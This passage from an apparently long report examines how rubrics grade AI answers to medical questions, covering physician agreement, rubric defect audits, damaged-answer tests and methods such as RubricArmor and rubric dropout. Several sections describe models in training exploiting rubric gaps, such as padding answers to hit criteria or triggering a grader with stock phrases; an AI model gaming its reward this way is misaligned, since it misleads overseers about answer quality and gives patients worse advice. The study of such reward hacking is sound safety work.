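Agreement varies from model to model. In the ClinConsensus test, the macro-F1 between the two groups of physicians was 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's answers, but 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's and 0.715 on Claude Opus 4.6's. If physicians disagree more about some models' answers, a strict grader may penalize those models more heavily than a lenient one would.

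On the full benchmark, changing the grader seems to have a moderate effect on the ranking of models. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with the grader trained on physicians' verdicts, two of the top three models and four of the top five stayed the same. The scores changed more than the ranking. But both graders used the same rubrics, so a criterion that wrongly favours long answers would favour them under either grader.

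Clinicians' preference rankings aren't a reliable reference either. Elhassan and colleagues found that the most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a problem with harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third. They report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failure rate, but the figures they list for 12 models give a correlation of about −0.06, which is practically no relationship. The models also didn't answer the same questions, and some had to interpret images of heart tracings, which were especially hard. The data are too uneven to show whether preferred models are safer or less safe.

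A better test would have physicians rank several models on the same questions without a rubric, then compare that ranking with the one from rubric scores. None of these studies did this.

### When physicians answer the questions themselves

Another check is to have physicians write answers and score those answers with the same rubric used for a model's. If the rubric measures good medical advice, competent physicians should score well.

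On ClinConsensus, answers written by physicians met only 34.0% of the criteria, as judged by a separate group of physicians. The models' published scores are higher, but they aren't directly comparable because they come from GPT-5.1, which grades more strictly than physicians. When physicians graded the models' answers to 250 cases, they marked 51.0% to 54.3% of the criteria as met. The models therefore lead by roughly 17 to 20 percentage points when physicians grade both, although the cases were not the same.

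This doesn't show that the models give better care, because the rubrics probably also count details that a good doctor would leave out. Also, most of the physicians who wrote and scored the answers were residents.

Physicians did better in *MedRealMM*, which uses real consultations from a Chinese internet hospital. The researchers scored the doctors' original replies to patients. For 200 of the cases, they also asked physicians to write new replies with plenty of time and access to reference material.

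| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with time and references | 60.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.66 |
| Physicians in routine practice | 50.33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.93 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.78 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.53 |

The routine replies had an advantage, because each rubric started from the original doctor's reply. The physicians with more time still scored almost ten points higher, so the revised rubrics don't simply reward resemblance to the original. The result also shows that a physician's score depends on working conditions, so "better than physicians" means little unless readers know how long the physicians had.

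The rubrics probably explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. ClinConsensus gives equal weight to 30 things an answer should do and has no penalties. MedRealMM has 3 to 19 criteria per case, deducts points for errors, and limits the length of replies, as the hospital's platform does. Across all of MedRealMM, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the doctors in routine practice did, but the doctors scored higher because they made fewer of the listed errors. Without those penalties, the models might well have scored higher than the doctors, as they did on ClinConsensus.

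The gap between doctors and models was largest when the patient's history was still incomplete. Doctors scored about 70 and every model scored below 50, because a good reply at that stage usually asks a question instead of giving advice. Since a short question can earn a high score, the benchmark doesn't always reward the fuller answer.

The scores that physicians' own answers receive are still a useful warning sign. If experienced physicians score far below models, other physicians should read the low-scoring answers without the rubric. If they find the answers adequate, the rubric is too demanding.

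### Evidence from science

All seven of these studies concern medicine. There is much less evidence about scientific answers, and the evidence on single criteria comes mainly from the grader tests in PaperBench and ProfBench. The gap between physics and chemistry in ProfBench suggests that a good result in one science may not hold in another.

Most of the evidence on whole answers comes from people who work on machine learning, including most of the ResearchQA annotators and all of the experts who compared research plans. None of these comparisons relied mainly on physicists, chemists or biologists.

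## Testing and revising a rubric

A designer can find many of a rubric's defects before using it to rank or train a model. The easiest check is to read the criteria closely. Grading answers with known faults takes more work, but it reveals defects that are hard to find by reading. Other defects appear only when a model trained on the rubric starts to exploit them.

### Auditing the text

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) listed eight defects to look for in a rubric. Three experts critiqued existing rubrics, GPT-5.2 proposed categories based on the critiques, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds. The experts worked through 85 rubrics for tasks such as coding, creative writing and long research reports.

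Three of the defects concern what a grader needs in order to reach a verdict:

- **Subjective:** A rubric for a study summary gives all 10 points if the summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed", without defining either term.
- **Ungrounded:** A rubric for adding up 30 invoices gives 10 points if "Totals are correct", but doesn't list the totals.
- **Missing:** A task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling.

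The rules for writing medical criteria already address vague wording and missing facts. A missing criterion is harder to notice, because the reader has to list everything the task requires and then check that each requirement has a criterion.

The other defects are bundled criteria, redundant criteria, misaligned or rigid criteria (such as requiring academic citations in a haiku), rubrics that give similar scores to answers of different quality, and hackable rubrics. A hackable rubric might require at least ten pros and ten cons without requiring any of them to be relevant.

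Qi and colleagues tested whether a model could find these defects by having GPT-5.2 label 50 rubrics that experts had also labelled. The last column of the table gives the estimated F1 score of a useless check that flags every rubric. If a share p of the rubrics has a defect, that score is 2p/(1 + p).

| Defect | Agreement between experts (kappa) | GPT-5.2 (F1) | Flagging every rubric (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
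| Subjective | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Bundled | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Hackable | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Similar scores for different quality | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Redundant | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

GPT-5.2 did best at detecting subjective wording, but that result is much less impressive than it looks because nearly three quarters of the rubrics had such wording. The model was somewhat useful for finding misaligned, missing and redundant criteria. It correctly identified no hackable rubrics, although the experts agreed fairly well on which ones were hackable.

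Rubrics written by models had subjective wording more often than rubrics written by people (86.7% compared with 52.6%), but they had misaligned or rigid criteria less often (20.0% compared with 63.2%). These percentages are rough because they seem to come from samples of only about 30 and 19 rubrics. Graders also disagreed with human preferences more often when using rubrics with more defects, but the correlation was only 0.16.

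### Planting defects in good rubrics

A later version of the paper, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality*, adds a ninth defect, weights that don't match what matters. It also drops one of the original eight and treats misaligned criteria and rigid criteria as separate types. The researchers introduced one type of defect at a time into copies of 60 human-written rubrics for office work and computing tasks, then measured how each defect changed the rubric.

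One of their measures comes from psychological testing. Five raters say whether a criterion is essential for judging the task:

**content validity ratio = (raters who call it essential − half the raters) ÷ half the raters**

If four of the five call it essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. A simple classifier using 17 such measures identified the planted defect 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked to name the defect directly and 12.5% for guessing.

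The five raters, however, were all GPT-5.5, playing roles such as an ambulance service's medical director. Three other models reproduced the largest effects, so a quirk of GPT-5.5 is unlikely, but all the models could share the same mistake. Rater error could also explain why, in 10 of 48 rubrics, the human authors tended to give more weight to the criteria that the raters considered less necessary.

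The experiment also showed that a measure of rubric quality can be gamed. Merging two criteria into one raised the criteria's average relevance, because a broader criterion covers more of the task. A program that revised rubrics to raise this average would keep merging criteria.

### Auditing clinical benchmarks

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini looked for the original eight defects in three clinical benchmarks. The table shows what GPT-5.4 flagged in HealthBench Professional and what a majority of five models flagged.

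| Defect | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Bundled | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criterion | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

The models disagreed widely. Their average kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect, and the share of rubrics they called hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The same models agreed well when they graded answers (0.74 to 0.88), so deciding whether an answer meets a criterion is evidently a much clearer task for them than deciding whether the criterion is good.

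No physician checked the flags, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates of how many criteria are faulty. The high rate of missing criteria is believable, since this benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation. But a designer can't use a warning that applies to nearly every rubric to decide where to start. The figure for misaligned criteria is more doubtful, because the definition includes requirements that go beyond the question. If a parent asks only how to bring down a baby's fever, a model could flag the criterion about whether to see a doctor, even though it is the most important one in the rubric.

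Auditing all of HealthBench Professional this way takes 1,660 model calls, one for each criterion and one for each conversation. These calls cost little compared with paying a physician to review the items they flag.

Dixit and Hosseini tested whether one defect, bundling, changes scores. They split each bundled criterion into equally weighted parts and had the same grader regrade the same answers. Suppose a criterion worth 8 points lists two actions, and an answer recommends one of them. Before the split, the answer earns 8 points if the criterion requires at least one action and 0 if it requires both. After the split, it earns 4 either way.

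As expected, splitting lowered the average score by 8.2 to 15.9 points in conversations with bundles of the first kind and raised it by 18.9 points in those with the second kind. Splitting every bundle across the whole benchmark lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their order unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 mental health conversations, most scores rose slightly because more than half of the "at least one" bundles there are penalties.

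Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled requirements as separate items, but this is good advice only for some bundles. The warfarin rubric gives 8 points for recommending either a different antibiotic or an early INR check. Splitting that criterion into two 4-point items would take 4 points from an answer that recommends only one of these, even though one is enough to fully protect the patient. They acknowledge that a criterion's author may have meant "at least one of", and that only clinicians can say which version scores answers better.

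### Grading damaged answers

A designer can test a rubric by damaging an answer on purpose and checking whether its score falls. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma did this with answers from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general requests. One test reversed the meaning of sentences, another deleted parts of the answer, and a third added irrelevant text.

Reversing sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, reversing a quarter of the sentences in a HealthBench answer would lower its score by roughly 0.1. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%.

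This is what one would expect from presence-based criteria, because an off-topic sentence doesn't remove the fact that met one.

*RubricAtlas* (2026) ran similar tests on 30 long research reports, with two model graders. Deleting all the text that answered a rubric question cut that question's score from 0.64 to 0.21 with one grader and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions that didn't rely on the deleted text barely changed. Adding 40% irrelevant text didn't detectably raise scores, though with so few reports the test could have missed gains of up to about 3 points.

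The researchers also graded the unaltered reports a second time, and one grader's scores shifted by 2.5 points. Any test with damaged answers needs this control. Without it, a designer may mistake the grader's inconsistency for an effect of the damage.

Both studies suggest that random padding is a poor way to gain points. Padding gains points when it targets particular criteria, as in the earlier edit test, where naming an item from the rubric raised the reward.

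A designer can also test a grader by reversing the criterion while keeping the answer the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small model to rewrite criteria from 1,000 HealthBench conversations to mean the opposite, and researchers checked the rewrites by hand. A verdict of "met" should then have become "not met", and vice versa. The grader made this change in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. If a grader barely responds to a reversed criterion, more careful wording is unlikely to help, so it makes sense to run this test before revising the rubric.

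None of these tests repairs the rubric, and randomly damaging answers exposes only some of its gaps. An answer with half its sentences reversed is easy to mark down, but a model in training will produce fluent answers that are wrong in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

### Searching for answers that exploit the rubric

A more demanding test is to look deliberately for bad answers that score well. *Rubricon* includes a prompt for having a model write the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. If that answer is clearly bad, the rubric has a gap.

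Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, turned this idea into a repair procedure called RubricArmor:

1. A model drafts a rubric from the question.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and says what is wrong with it.
3. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks.
4. A judge that can't see the rubric checks that the fault is real and serious.
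5. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are still intact.

The procedure repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a revision. In one example, an answer says that Paris is the capital of France but puts the city in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the procedure adds a criterion about the location.

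In the feverish baby example, an attacker could write an answer that meets all the good criteria and avoids aspirin but recommends ibuprofen. The repair model would then add a criterion about ibuprofen, if the judge knew that the drug is unsuitable for babies under three months.

The researchers measured the improvement on nine sets of answer pairs, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and safety. In each pair, one answer is known to be better, and a good rubric should give it the higher score. The table shows the average accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

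| How the model made the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First draft from the question | 70.1% |
| Revised after describing possible faults without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Revised after writing answers that pass but have no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Refined with the *Chasing the Tail* method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The second row fits the results of the text audits. Asking a model to criticize its own rubric achieved little, while making it write a bad answer that the rubric would pass helped much more. The rubrics hardly became longer (in one group of tests, the average went from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria), so most of the gain must have come from better criteria rather than more of them.

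The size of the gain depends on the model that writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with the stronger GLM-5.1.

The team also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 general questions and tested them on HealthBench Hard. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. The scores aren't comparable with published ones, because the team set negative scores to zero before averaging.

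| Measure and model | Before training | First-draft rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | 19.7 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 22.3 | 24.4 | 23.8 |
| Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | 31.8 | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| Communication, Qwen2.5-3B | 46.6 | 45.2 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Communication, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 56.3 |
| Communication, Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 |

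RubricArmor was clearly the best method on communication, but it was the best on accuracy for only one of the three models, so the evidence that it makes medical answers more correct is weak. However, the training questions weren't chosen for medicine, and medical rubrics might have helped more.

Models did all the checking, except for the physicians' criteria in this last test. The same model served as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer. If it can't identify a dose as wrong, it won't choose that dose as a deliberate fault when attacking or confirm it as one when judging. RubricArmor should therefore be better at closing gaps in reasoning and instructions than at catching the medical errors that rubrics most often miss. Using a physician as the judge would address this but cost much more.

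Each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, but the designer runs them only once, before training. For more than half of the questions, the process stopped after three rounds in a row without a revision. For many of these, the first draft apparently never changed, either because it was already sound or because the attacker wasn't good enough to find its flaws.

### Comparing strong answers

RubricArmor improves a rubric by using bad answers that pass it, while *Chasing the Tail* uses the differences between two good answers. The second method raised the trained model's HealthBench score in the experiment described earlier, but it needs answers from very good models for every question, and only a model grader using physicians' criteria confirmed the improvement.

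In the comparison by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, rubrics refined in this way slightly lowered communication scores for all three models in the table above. In a general test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on these rubrics won 40.0% of comparisons against a reference model, slightly more than the one trained with RubricArmor (39.6%). After an adjustment for answer length, it won slightly less often than the RubricArmor model (31.9% compared with 33.6%). Strong answers often differ in how much they include, so criteria based on those differences may reward length. However, the gaps are small, and the figures come from the developers of a competing method.

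*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a test of whether rubrics reward length and formatting. The researchers kept the better answer short and lengthened the worse one or added formatting to it. Rubric scores then generally favored the better answer less often, most noticeably on chat and safety questions. Showing the rubric writer alternative answers reduced the problem because it discouraged style criteria that the question didn't call for. A physician could run the same test by adding headings and a table to a poor answer and checking that it still scores lower than a plain, correct one.

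Revising a rubric can also introduce new faults. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that natural-looking edits could pass the usual checks and leave benchmark performance intact, yet lower a grader's accuracy in the field of interest by up to 27.9%. After revising a medical rubric, a designer should therefore regrade a fixed set of medical answers that clinicians have already compared, since an average score across many subjects could hide a loss of accuracy in medicine.

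### Adding criteria as the model changes

A rubric can pass all these tests and still fail in training, because the model's answers change. For example, the model might learn to put ten paragraphs of background before telling the parent to have the baby seen, and nobody may have thought to test for that.

Rezaei and colleagues (2025) address this in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* by updating the rubric during training. Their method compares answers from the model in training with reference answers and turns the differences into new criteria. In the baby example, comparing the long answer with an earlier, shorter one could produce a criterion requiring the answer to begin with the advice to see a doctor.

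Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that this approach can only respond to behaviour the model has already shown. The model earns some reward for each new trick before the rubric is updated. The comparisons also add to the cost of training. Physicians have little chance to check criteria added during a run, so a faulty one could immediately start rewarding the wrong behaviour. Using RubricArmor before training and this method during it would cover more than either does alone, but the new criteria would still need to be reviewed later.

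### Hiding criteria during training

Rubric Dropout, the method by Yang, Guo and colleagues that hides some criteria at each training step, doesn't repair the rubric at all. With equal weights, the reward is:

**reward = criteria met among those kept ÷ number of criteria kept**

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, and the grader wrongly credits one of them whenever an answer contains a stock phrase. Without dropout, the phrase adds 1/20 to the reward at every step. If dropout hides half of the criteria, the phrase adds 1/10 at about half of the steps and nothing at the others. The average gain is the same, so dropout probably helps by making the reward less predictable, since the grader rarely uses the same set of criteria twice.

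Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If the phrase satisfies two criteria and each is hidden independently half the time, at least one of them remains at 75% of the steps (1 − 0.5²). Hiding the two together lowers this to 50%, which fits the finding that dropping similar criteria as a group worked better.

In the experiments described earlier, dropout slowed but did not stop the fall in scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a second model that used the same criteria as the training grader. Experts did not confirm the result.

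Dropout takes almost no extra work, and hiding half of the criteria should roughly halve the number of grading calls when the grader checks each one separately. But it hides good criteria as often as bad ones. At about half of the training steps, the baby rubric would give no points for advising same-day assessment. A designer could exempt the essential criteria from dropout, but the model could then exploit any weakness in them throughout training.
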